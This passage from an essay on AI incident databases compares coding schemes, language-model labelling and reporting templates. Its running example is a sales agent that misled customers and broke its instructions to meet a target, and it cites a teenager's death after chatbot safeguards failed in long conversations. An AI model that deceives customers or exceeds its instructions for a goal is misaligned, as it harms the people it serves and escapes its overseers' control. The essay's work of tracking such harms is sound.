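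A language model checks whether each incident in a database matches the subject and the risk event. It can label each match true, false or indeterminate, and it also estimates how many cases of harm the record covers. Adam Raine's death, for example, could count towards separate questions about self-harm, teenagers and safeguards that fail in long conversations, without anyone having to decide which was the main one.

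The analyst also chooses what to count as one case. An analyst studying misled customers would count 40 cases in the sales agent's week, while an analyst studying agents that broke their instructions to meet a target would count one.

An incident is a partial match if it fits only some parts of the question. Suppose the question is about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help. Mengesha and colleagues would count an adult's suicide or a teenager's attempt as a partial match. If partial matches greatly outnumber full ones, the question may be too narrow, and the analyst can revise it. Single-label coding can't provide this warning. However, the software Mengesha and colleagues describe counts a match as partial only if the model outputs "indeterminate" for at least one part. A report that clearly gives the victim's age as 40 might therefore not count, and the analyst might not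 notice that the question is too narrow.

The software also doesn't report a trend if either period has fewer than three full matches. The AI Incident Database had only two for the self-harm question in 2024, so it couldn't support a trend by itself. The OECD monitor had 8 full matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, they had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

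How well a model answers a new question depends on the text it is given. By default, that text is the incident's title, the editor's short description and the names of the parties. An analyst can add the first linked report, but the software cuts it off at 4,000 characters. If the description of the sales agent incident covered the angry customers but not the training, the model would miss the incident when asked about misalignment, even if the tenth linked article explained the training in full.

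In a small test on two questions, the model agreed with human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other. For chatbots, the average kappa for a full match was 0.81 between the model and a person and 0.68 between two people. Three people rated one question and four rated the other, so this is only a rough check.

The larger demand is on the analyst's time. A single question takes one to two hours to evaluate, including estimates of how many people were exposed, so replacing a chart of the 24 MIT subdomains would take 24 to 48 hours. Reusing tested questions, as drug-safety officers do with MedDRA's standardised queries, would save much of the work. But reused questions wouldn't reveal problems that nobody has thought of, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't identify new ways for AI to cause harm. Someone browsing a list of labelled incidents is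 more likely to notice one.

### Which design suits whom?

A regulator should use separate axes that allow several values. It has to check each legal condition separately anyway, and it can require companies to provide information that journalists can't get. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that would work well with this design. A company files an initial report, follow-ups and a final report under one number, and states whether facts such as dates are known, estimated or unknown. The first report on the sales agent could record the customers' losses and leave the cause unknown, and the final one could add the training and the missing checks. The template can also cover several AI systems in one incident. To limit the burden, the first report includes only what a company can reasonably provide at that stage.

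For a company's safety team, a primary label with secondary ones is probably best, as long as the primary label records who leads the response, not what caused the incident. The team has the logs, handles relatively few incidents and needs someone to be responsible for each. In the sales agent's case, the people who train the model could lead, while a secondary label would make sure someone also starts reading transcripts. A single cause label can be enough for routine faults. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, engineers with a short rulebook assigned single causes very consistently, but they had only four categories and knew the systems directly.

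A public database is the hardest case, because its users want different things and its coders mostly work from news reports. Its maintainers should record every label that applies, on separate axes, and keep the articles searchable so that other people can research their own questions. A language model can assign the first labels. People should then label a random sample without seeing the model's answers, which would avoid the main weakness in *RiskNet*'s agreement figure. The database should also include who or what added each label, as the Agent Incident Registry does. Relevance scores are worth testing here, but I would not make them the main record until someone has shown that coders can agree on them.

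### If you must keep one label

Some organisations will keep a single label because of their software, budget or legal obligations. They can still prevent most of the damage with three inexpensive safeguards.

Institutions that keep a single label should publish their precedence rule, which decides the label when an incident fits more than one class. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and a second engineer separately classified 20 AI failures and agreed on every one. In two of the cases, a model had invented legal advice or citations, which fit hallucination by mechanism and legal liability by consequence. Both coders went by the consequence. The study treats their agreement as strong evidence that the classes are unambiguous, but a shared habit could equally explain it. A reader who knows the rule can see that the count for hallucination is too low. Coders also need the rule, or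 they will each invent their own.

They should also store the coder's second choice of category, and leave that field blank if no other category applies. In the Agent Incident Registry, keeping a second mechanism wherever a record has one would raise the share of labels preserved from 47% to 83%.

Finally, they should report which categories overlap and how often. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* includes a chart of the pairs of categories on which its three language models disagreed. Any repository that uses several models could produce one from votes it already has. The chart shows where a person should look first, though disagreement doesn't prove that both labels apply. Repositories that record runner-up labels can report overlap more simply. In the second year of the earlier example, where manipulation always takes priority, the line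 "Misalignment: 8 incidents as the main label, 32 more as the runner-up" under the chart would be enough to keep readers from concluding that misalignment was rare.
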